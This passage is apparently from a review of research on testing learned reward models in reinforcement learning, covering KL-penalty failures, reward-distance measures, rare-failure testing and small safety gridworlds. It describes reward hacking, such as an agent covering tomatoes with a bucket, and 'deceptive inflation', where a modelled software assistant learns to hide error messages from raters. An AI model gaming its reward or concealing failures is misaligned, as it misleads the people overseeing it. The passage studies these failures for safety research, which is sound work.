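With a strong penalty, the agent does slightly better than the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the true reward collapses while the predicted reward keeps rising, so someone who could see only the predictions would have no reason to stop weakening the penalty.

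Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information designers provide about what they want, there is some proxy and some degree of restraint with which the agent improves on the starting point. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree of restraint without the true reward.

They argue that specifying a safe fixed reward for an unrestrained and very capable agent would take an impractical amount of information. The designers would have to describe a safe outcome, plus alternatives in case it was out of reach. They suggest that this description could take millions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because a reward model is meant to generalise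 from one case to another. They also prove a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them.

Fluri and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for regularised policies than for unregularised ones. If the reward model is accurate enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, which guarantees little when the reference policy is poor. For any fixed error in the reward model, some data distributions are still unsafe.

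Fluri et al. prove a separate theorem for RLHF with a KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one bad response to which the reference policy assigns a low enough probability, then some reward model predicts the raters' choices within the permitted error but still leads the regularised policy to high regret. Language models assign a tiny probability to most possible responses, so they expect the condition to hold in practice.

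The KL penalty can't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in a billion tries has a KL divergence of about 21. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 2.1 points, so the response becomes worthwhile if the reward model overrates it by slightly more than that.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly. They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy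 can get an enormous predicted reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and earning no more true reward.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 100 million tries, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. A policy that gives this response once in 100,000 tries gains an average of 10 points of predicted reward, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is below 0.0001. Almost all of its behaviour is unchanged, so an ordinary inspection would not reveal why its score is higher.

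Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open-source reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set was ambiguous. This is mildly encouraging, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of the true reward, which they think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

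Capping the predicted reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure. It would not have helped with the 1,000 outcomes, where no prediction was above +2 and the damage came from the size of the true loss.

### Comparing reward functions directly

Training an agent to test a reward model is slow. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that it can also be dangerous in healthcare or on the road. And the agent can pass the test even when the reward model is wrong. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A is unavailable after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

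Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward with the true one directly, using *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. For instance, a programmer might give a robot a point for every metre it moves towards the kitchen and take one away for every metre it moves back. Without discounting, the total bonus depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so the robot can't gain by going back and forth. *Potential shaping* is the general form of this bonus and allows for discounting.

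EPIC then takes a sample of steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions. The distance between them is

√[(1 − ρ) / 2].

It is 0 when the rewards rise and fall together and 1 when they are exact opposites. Doubling every reward makes no difference.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models on synthetic feedback and wrote a deliberately misleading reward function called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The returns below are calculated with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

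| Reward function | EPIC distance, random steps | EPIC distance, expert's steps | EPIC distance, mixture | Return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Agents trained on learned rewards with small distances performed well, even after Gleave and colleagues moved the wall. But Mirage seemed better than the reward learned from preferences unless the sample mixed random and expert steps, because neither kind alone visited the misleading spot often enough. They concluded that any method that treats a reward model as a black box can predict the model's effects only for the steps the method samples. The mixture worked because it happened to reach the misleading spot, but in a larger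 environment nobody would know which spots to include.

They also prove that EPIC limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K measures how much more often the best policies take any given step than the sample does. Even a small EPIC distance may guarantee very little. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 1, their size is 1, K is 10 and γ is 0.9. An EPIC distance of 0.01 then guarantees only that the regret is at most 16, when the largest possible regret is 20.

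Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, argue in *STARC* (2023) that EPIC's bound is the wrong kind. They call a measure *sound* if a small distance guarantees a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound depends instead on the overall size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the choice of policy makes little difference.

This can happen when most of the reward is for steps that the environment doesn't allow, such as a robot driving through a wall. Suppose two reward functions agree about the impossible steps but have opposite preferences among the possible ones. If the part they share is 100 times the size of the part on which they differ, the EPIC distance is about 0.01, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. EPIC's bound still holds, because the loss is small compared with the rewards for driving through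 walls, but it doesn't help the robot's owner, who loses everything the robot could have achieved.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses information about which steps are possible. It removes potential shaping, averages each action's reward over the states it can lead to, rescales the result and measures the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC is both sound and *complete*. Completeness means that a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies has a correspondingly large regret.

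On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC was harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the estimate for exactly opposite ones was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, so STARC could help choose between candidates there, but it could not support a rule such as "deploy if the distance is below 0.1".

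Realistic samples make these measures harder to use. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a grid with 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 possible pairs of starting and finishing squares. A robot that moves one square at a time can move between fewer than 400 of these pairs. EPIC needs rewards for many of the other pairs, which a data set of real behaviour won't contain. Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, works better when steps are missing. STARC avoids the problem but has to estimate the long-term value of states, which takes more computation.

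EPIC, STARC and the newer alternative can show that a learned reward is right only if someone already has the true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human feedback, or comparing several reward models and trusting the largest group that agrees. But the models in that group might also agree because they all learned from raters with the same blind spot.

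### When raters see only part of what happened

Fluri and colleagues do not address whether the feedback is right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when raters judge from incomplete information. In its model, the agent sees everything, but the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file. The rater works out what probably happened, uses that to estimate the reward, and chooses between trajectories accordingly.

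One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. It can hide error messages, so a silent log could mean that the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it. In the illustrative numbers below, the rater sees a silent log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True reward | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | Success | +6 | +6 |
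| It failed and the error was visible | Error | −2 | −2 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| The assistant skipped it | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

If half of all installations fail, an assistant that shows errors earns 2 on average, and the rater also estimates 2. An assistant that hides errors earns 0.5, but the rater estimates 2.5, so training on this feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, the feedback stops favoring hiding once the rater thinks a silent log has more than a 40% chance of being a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on this task, they found a similar switching point exactly where their theory predicted.

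In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes the rater overestimate its performance more, and so gets a better score. In the opposite problem, *overjustification*, the policy gives up true reward to stop the rater underestimating its performance. For example, an assistant might fill the screen with details of a successful installation that the user would rather not see, because the rater would otherwise suspect it of doing nothing.

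Lang and colleagues consider the case where each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if the feedback favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, so collecting more labels would not solve the problem.

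Having the reward model account for the rater's limited view sometimes works, but feedback can still leave the objective undetermined, even if the designer knows what the rater believes after every observation. Lang and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the rewards for different trajectories could change without affecting any of the rater's estimates, because the changes cancel out.

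In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value, which is 6. Both could be worth 6, or success could be worth 0 with the messages on and 12 with them off. Training on a reward model that assigns 0 and 12 will teach the assistant to switch off error messages, even though the model describes the rater's beliefs perfectly.

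Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small set-ups with a synthetic rater. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the objective undetermined. They also prove that a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes limited damage when the feedback would otherwise determine the objective. But real raters' beliefs are hard to write down and differ from person to person.

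ReQueST's simulated user could see everything that mattered, so its tests could not have detected deceptive inflation. A test that could detect it would show the simulated user only the log and score the agent on the full state.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Even when every failure is visible, a short test reveals little about rare ones. If an agent fails each episode independently with probability p, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

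| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that completes 100 episodes without a crash might still have a crash rate of almost 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 episodes without a crash. If one crash occurs, they need about 47,000 episodes in total.

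The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure would be. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of good driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash, and the company would have to start again if it changed the software in a way that affected the driving.

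The calculation assumes that the test episodes resemble those the agent will meet in use and that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only one failure in ten, 30,000 episodes with no noticed failures show that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, not one in 10,000.

Testing one agent thoroughly also reveals little about the method that produced it, since another training run may produce a different agent. Reddy and colleagues did three runs for ReQueST. Even if three runs all produce safe agents, up to 63% of runs could still produce an unsafe one, by the same 95% standard. Reducing this bound to 5% would take 59 safe runs. This uncertainty matters more to a researcher who recommends the method to others than to a company that trains one agent and tests it extensively.

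### Searching for failures

Testers can find rare failures faster by starting from situations where failure is likely. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict whether an agent will fail from a given starting point. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples to train this predictor, so they use failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They then generate many starting points, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

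The experiments applied this search to a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where it meant falling over. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent had needed to learn to stand. The search typically found a fall in 33 episodes. It typically found a car crash in 5 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

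A search of this kind finds failures but doesn't show how common they are, because it concentrates on difficult cases. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*. If the tester runs a starting point 50 times as often as it would occur naturally, each failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This gives the right failure rate on average if every starting point that can cause a failure could be selected.

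The saving is smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure, but still large. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. The method also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing could not distinguish them. The search exposed the weaker ones and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

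Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the simulator, but the agent may still be unsafe if the search finds none. The predictor learns from weaker versions of the agent, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work if the final agent fails in completely different ways. When the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous starting point as safe, the tester rarely tries it, so the estimated failure rate will often be too low. The researchers reduce this risk by running random tests alongside the search, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. But if the random tests find no failures either, the only firm bound is the one in the table.

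This weakness is especially serious for reward hacking. A humanoid still learning to stand falls for much the same reasons as one that has nearly mastered it, but an agent may be able to exploit a flaw in its reward model only once it is skilled, so its earlier versions would provide no examples of this failure. If Marklund and colleagues are right that catastrophes come from competence, this search is least likely to predict the most harmful failures.

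The search also needs a definition of failure that a program can check. The simulator reports when a car has hit a wall or a humanoid's head has dropped below a certain height. If raters disagree about what counts as a failure, the experimenters have to choose a definition before the search begins.

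## Small environments built to isolate one failure

When an agent with a learned reward fails at a realistic task, the cause is often unclear. The labels may have been wrong, the reward model may have learned the wrong rule from good labels, or the agent may have trained badly on a good reward. In a very small environment, a researcher can rule out most of these explanations because so little else can go wrong.

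In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares and suggested using them as "minimal safety checks". They argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on such a grid is also unlikely to behave safely in a real safety-critical setting, where testing is much harder.

### The tomato grid

In one of these tasks, an agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares. At every step, each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One square contains a bucket, and an agent that steps there puts it over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. If the agent stays there for a full 100-step episode, it collects the maximum reward while about 95% of the initially watered tomatoes dry out (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

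The experimenters also keep a *performance function*, a second score hidden from the agent. In this task, it counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, which earned them a high reward but a poor performance score.

Leike and colleagues call this a *specification problem*, because the reward differs from what the designer wants. In a *robustness problem*, the reward is right but something makes it hard to earn. In one such task, an agent trains to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge moved by one square. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, but the two algorithms averaged −78.5 and −72.5 in the test, and some agents ran straight at the lava. An agent that handled the change better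 would earn more reward, so ordinary training favours solutions to robustness problems. It doesn't favour solutions to the tomato problem, because standing in the bucket already earns the most.

One objection is that the tomato task is unfair because the bucket could just as well be a switch for a sprinkler, and the agent's reward would be the same in either case. Leike and colleagues accept this, but reply that designers of real systems will make similar mistakes in specifying rewards, and that an agent could get the missing information elsewhere. For instance, it could ask people about hypothetical situations, an approach ReQueST used two years later. But the bucket would also fool a rater who saw the garden only through the agent's camera.

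They left reward learning itself out of the suite because it was harder to turn into a grid task.

### Unit tests for reward learning

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) argue in *DERAIL* that realistic benchmarks are slow and unreliable and can't isolate the cause of a failure. They instead built tasks that resemble the unit tests programmers write to check one part of a program at a time. Each task is as simple as possible and tests one ability or common fault.

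| Task | What the agent has to do | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose between a safe path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut with a 50% chance of −100 | Allowing for bad luck |
| EarlyTerm | Continue or end an episode in which every step is worth +1 (or −1 in a second version) | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Find the centre of a grid despite 20 meaningless extra inputs | Ignoring irrelevant information |
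| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row before getting any reward | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a curve | Continuous control |
| LargestSum | Decide which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Coping with many inputs |
| InitShift | Start from a different place than the expert did | Distribution shift |
| ProcGoal | Reach a goal on a large grid, usually from an unfamiliar place | Generalisation |
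| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping pairs | Learning a rule that involves comparisons |

RiskyPath is the closest of these to a high-stakes decision. An older method of learning rewards from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator can control which outcome occurs. This makes the shortcut in RiskyPath look attractive, because it sometimes reaches the goal sooner. The method did badly there, as Freire and colleagues had predicted, while a later version without the assumption did well.

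The main case study was an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method, with labels calculated from the true reward. It did worse on Branching than methods that learn from demonstrations. An agent choosing at random between two options at each of ten steps finds the reward about once in 1,024 attempts, and the reward model needs several examples of it to learn.

Freire and colleagues traced the problem to how the method chooses clips, which come from a policy that is already maximising the predicted reward. Suppose the agent first reaches an excellent state halfway through training. The reward model has not been trained on this state, so its prediction there is arbitrary and probably lower than for a fairly good state it has been trained on. Training then steers the agent away from the excellent state, and the rater never compares it with anything.

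They tried three fixes: training the policy more slowly, making 10% of the agent's actions random while collecting clips, and giving the agent a bonus for behaviour that was rare in earlier queries. All three raised the score on Branching. The random actions gave the most stable results across the suite. The bonus made the agent do badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, possibly because the agent explored too much. A single score from a complex task would not have separated these effects.

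This flaw probably affects larger tasks too. PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm for simulated robots, begins by training the agent to behave in varied ways, because its designers also found that early clips were too similar to be informative.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Fluri and colleagues' proofs did not establish how likely a neural network is to learn an accurate but harmful reward model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that this happens readily in simulations of a robot arm reaching for a target, a care robot feeding a patient and another scratching a patient's itch. They generated varied behaviour by replacing between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to compare every pair of the resulting 324 trajectories, which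 gave 52,326 error-free labels per task.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The last column is a control, which shows that the reinforcement-learning algorithm could do each task when it had the right reward. Tien and colleagues also scored both policies with the learned reward, and it rated the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks, so the fault lay in the reward model.

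They call this *reward misidentification*. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's face from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the movement itself, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, partly because fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

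Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was one the reward model needed.

Noisy labels led to worse behaviour even when the reward model's accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. In one experiment where under 3% of the labels were wrong, adding more data with the same share of errors seemed to do harm. EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions, was also misleading. On the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that agents reached after training, its distance was larger (0.164 against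 0.130).

When the reward model's input left out what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. So the agent could feed the patient without information about the food, but the reward model needed it to learn the right reward.

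Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the states in the training data, but it exploited the penalty too. Collecting new comparisons over 50 rounds of training didn't solve the problem either.

### Training a fresh agent

Experimenters often judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show that this can hide faults in the reward. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent often learned something quite different and earned little true reward.

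McKinney and colleagues ran their main test in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of feedback while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the original agent practised more, it earned more true reward, but the new agent earned less. The researchers think this happens because a well-practised agent supplies clips of good running but few of the stages between falling about and running well, so the reward model gives a beginner little guidance.

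They studied a second cause in a small world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes predicted a very high reward there. When the reward model was a single neural network, some new agents pursued these falsely predicted rewards and earned almost nothing. When it was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging reduced the false predictions. The original agents performed about the same either way, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

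Someone who only needs the original agent, in the exact environment where it trained, can discard the reward model. But a company that updates its robots would probably want to reuse the reward model to train the next version.

### Simulated users who make mistakes

The simulated users in these experiments mostly gave perfect answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed some that don't, and tested learning algorithms with them on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. For clips of H steps, their general formula for the probability of preferring clip A is

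P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(β × (R(B) − R(A)))], where R = Σ γ^(H−t) × (reward at step t).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The constant β sets how reliably the user picks the better clip, from chance at 0 to no errors as β becomes very large. The constant γ, when below 1, makes the user short-sighted by giving earlier steps less weight. With γ at 0.9, as in B-Pref, a crash worth −10 that happens 20 steps before the end of a clip counts as −1.2. This user would prefer that clip to one with a harmless stumble worth −2 in its final step.

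Other simulated users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, call similar clips equal, or skip a pair when both clips are bad. Lee and colleagues changed one habit at a time to measure its effect. The algorithms often did badly with users who gave wrong answers. Skipping and declaring ties did much less harm, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than always choosing a winner.

Tien and colleagues used similar simulated users, but found that skipping led to much worse behaviour, even though the reward model was at least as accurate as with perfect labels. One possible reason is that they trained a fresh agent on a fixed set of comparisons, while Lee and colleagues scored an agent that kept receiving feedback as it learned. A user who skips all pairs of bad clips never says which is worse. This missing feedback matters little if the agent soon stops behaving badly, but it would matter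 a great deal for a car that has to choose between hitting a bollard and hitting a pedestrian.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A small test is supposed to be more informative when a method fails than when it passes. Suppose that half of all new methods would be safe in a difficult setting, and that safe methods fail the small test 5% of the time while unsafe ones fail it 20% of the time. A failure then lowers the chance that a method is safe from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it only to 54%. Leike and colleagues similarly say of their own grids that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

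The clearest evidence that success in a small environment may not carry over comes from Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on a limited number of layouts and tested them on new ones, counting any fall into lava as a catastrophe. The reward was written in code, so the study tested safe behaviour in new layouts, not reward learning. On 5-by-5 grids, averaging nine networks or adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves made catastrophes much rarer. In CoinRun, a running and jumping video game, averaging five agents made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains this. On the grid, an agent falls into lava one step after the wrong move, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, when it can no longer avoid it.

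McKinney and colleagues also found that training the original agent for longer made the learned reward worse in HalfCheetah but had no significant effect of this kind in their small environments, so a small test would have missed the fault.

HalfCheetah can expose a reward model's faults or hide them, depending on the clips. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Tien and colleagues found the usual misidentification there with 780 comparisons, but with 52,326 the reward model correctly preferred the better policy. Their data ranged from random flailing to expert running, whereas McKinney and colleagues got their worst results from data that was almost all good running.

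Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, argue that standard benchmarks can't easily test for this kind of confusion, so they added misleading clues to six grid tasks. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign of success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else.

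Failures can also mislead. If a quirk of the small test made safe methods fail 20% of the time too, a failure in the earlier example would not help distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones. EarlyTerm may have such a quirk. Christiano and colleagues' method sometimes matched the expert there and sometimes did no better than chance. Every step in EarlyTerm has the same reward, so any two clips of equal length are tied and the reward model keeps its random initial values. In a richer task, comparisons would at least show which steps are better than others. But EarlyTerm also exposes a real gap, because equal-length clips can't show whether it is good for an episode to continue, as with the robot that has to leave a building.

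Sometimes the training algorithm is at fault. The HalfCheetah agent trained on 52,326 comparisons succeeded only 33% of the time, although its reward model ranked the two policies correctly. Tien and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning that needed better tuning. Freire and colleagues mostly used default settings, and on Sort even an agent given the true reward didn't always match the expert. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, all four methods did so poorly that they couldn't be ranked.

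In the tomato grid, an algorithm that maximises only the visible reward will fail if it maximises well. The result is a fair warning about maximising only the visible reward, but it can't be used to rank two algorithms that both do so.

A failure is strong evidence against a learned reward if an agent given the true reward succeeds at the same task and the learned reward scores the worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues' three robot tasks meet both conditions.

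### Environments and labels in 2026

Researchers still test preference learning mainly on simulated robots with known rewards, including in work on safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), like ReQueST, uses feedback to teach an agent which behaviour is unsafe. The agent is given its reward but must learn a separate *cost* from comparisons and from labels that mark whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. It then maximises its reward while keeping the average predicted cost below a limit.

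They argue that the Bradley–Terry model is badly suited to this because it learns the order of trajectories' costs better than their size. Suppose nine trips cost 10 each, a tenth costs 110, and the average must not exceed 15. The true average is 20. A model that predicts 10 for each of the nine trips and 30 for the tenth ranks them correctly, but its average is 12, so the agent wrongly treats the average as within the limit. Accidents tend to produce such extreme costs, since one collision often leads to others.

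Their remedy, called a dead zone, trains the model to predict costs for unsafe trajectories that are well above the limit instead of just past it. With the limit set at 0, a standard model that predicts a cost of 1 for an unsafe trajectory assigns a 73% chance that it is unsafe, and the training penalty is 0.31. With a dead zone of 1, the same predicted cost implies only a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.69, and training raises the predicted cost further.

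The table gives results for three tasks in which a simulated robot moves among obstacles. Each collision costs 1 point.

| Task | Cost limit | True cost, dead-zone method | True cost, standard Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, dead-zone method | Accuracy, standard Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 87% | 85% |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 86% | 84% |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 80% | 82% |

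The new method stayed within the limit each time, and the standard one never did. On Button, the standard model was more accurate but still led to more collisions, which agrees with Tien and colleagues' finding about accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested three walking robots, two motorway scenarios in a driving simulator and a small language model.

These are good results for a comparison between two ways of learning a cost, but they provide little evidence about how the method would perform when stakes are high. On Button, an agent that collides 37 times in a 1,000-step episode counts as safe. Except in the language task, which used human labels, a program calculated all 20,000 labels from the true costs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free feedback. The trajectories for 18,000 of those labels came from an agent running the algorithm that served as their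 upper bound, which trains on the true costs and so could not be used where those costs were unknown.

Programs also supplied the labels in other work from the same year. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) calculates them from the reward built into Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses four simulated walking and running robots and a program that imitates several users with different tastes. Following B-Pref, it then corrupts 16% or 28% of the labels.

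Some studies did use feedback from people, on similar tasks and sometimes from very small groups. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers labelled clips of a running robot themselves, answering 200 queries for each of two conflicting goals. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recruited four people from outside robotics for its robot-arm tasks and reused older human labels for its walking robots. *PrefMoE* (2026) also reused crowdsourced labels, for walking robots and mazes.

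The problem with early endings that DERAIL exposed in 2020 still affects how researchers set up their tasks. *PAWS* (2026) uses four walking and running tasks, some of which normally end an episode when the robot falls over. It turns off early endings in all four so that every episode lasts 250 steps and the clips are consistent.

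## Experiments in which people gave the feedback

When Christiano and colleagues introduced their preference-learning method in 2017, they paid contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They also ran the same tasks with a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36.

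On most of the robot tasks, human answers were at least half as useful as the program's, and at best equally useful. On the Atari games, agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback was less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. In Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

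Feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program on two tasks. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent more guidance. For a four-legged robot called Ant, raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. But each human result came from a single training run, while the program's results were averages of three or five, so small differences between them mean little.

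In all of these tasks, the agent was free to fail as often as it liked while it learned.

### Apples and a cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST, which learns from imaginary clips, with human contractors in place of the simulated user. Their agent moves around a 3D arena, which it sees in the first person, and eats apples by walking up to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, and the episode ends if the agent falls off.

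Twenty contractors spent eight hours each, 160 hours in total, exploring the arena, with instructions to see as much of it as possible without falling. They produced about 15,000 recordings, which were used to train a neural network to predict what the agent would see next. Judging the imaginary clips it generated took only another 10 person-hours. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve, called a *reward sketch*, whose height gave the reward at each moment. The first 500 sketches covered random movements, and another 200 covered clips to which the reward model gave very high or very low scores.

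The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training.

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors as they explored. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent them, and think that rewarding contractors for being careful would bring the number close to zero. But on a real cliff, those falls would have been accidents in machines under human control. ReQueST removes the danger of the agent causing accidents during training, but people can still cause them while making the recordings.

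To test whether the method needed such accidents to learn from, Rahtz and colleagues repeated the whole process, including a new set of sketches, without any recording that contained a fall. The agent was about as safe as before. This is reassuring for dangers that people can approach without harm, such as an edge they can see from a few steps away.

Sketches also worked much better than the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" from the original ReQueST tests. With those labels, the agent could barely eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A sketch gives the model something to learn from in every frame, even when the apple is still some way off.

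The agent took about 15 minutes on 50 computers to plan a 15-second episode, which was too slow for most real uses.

### Tampering with the reward

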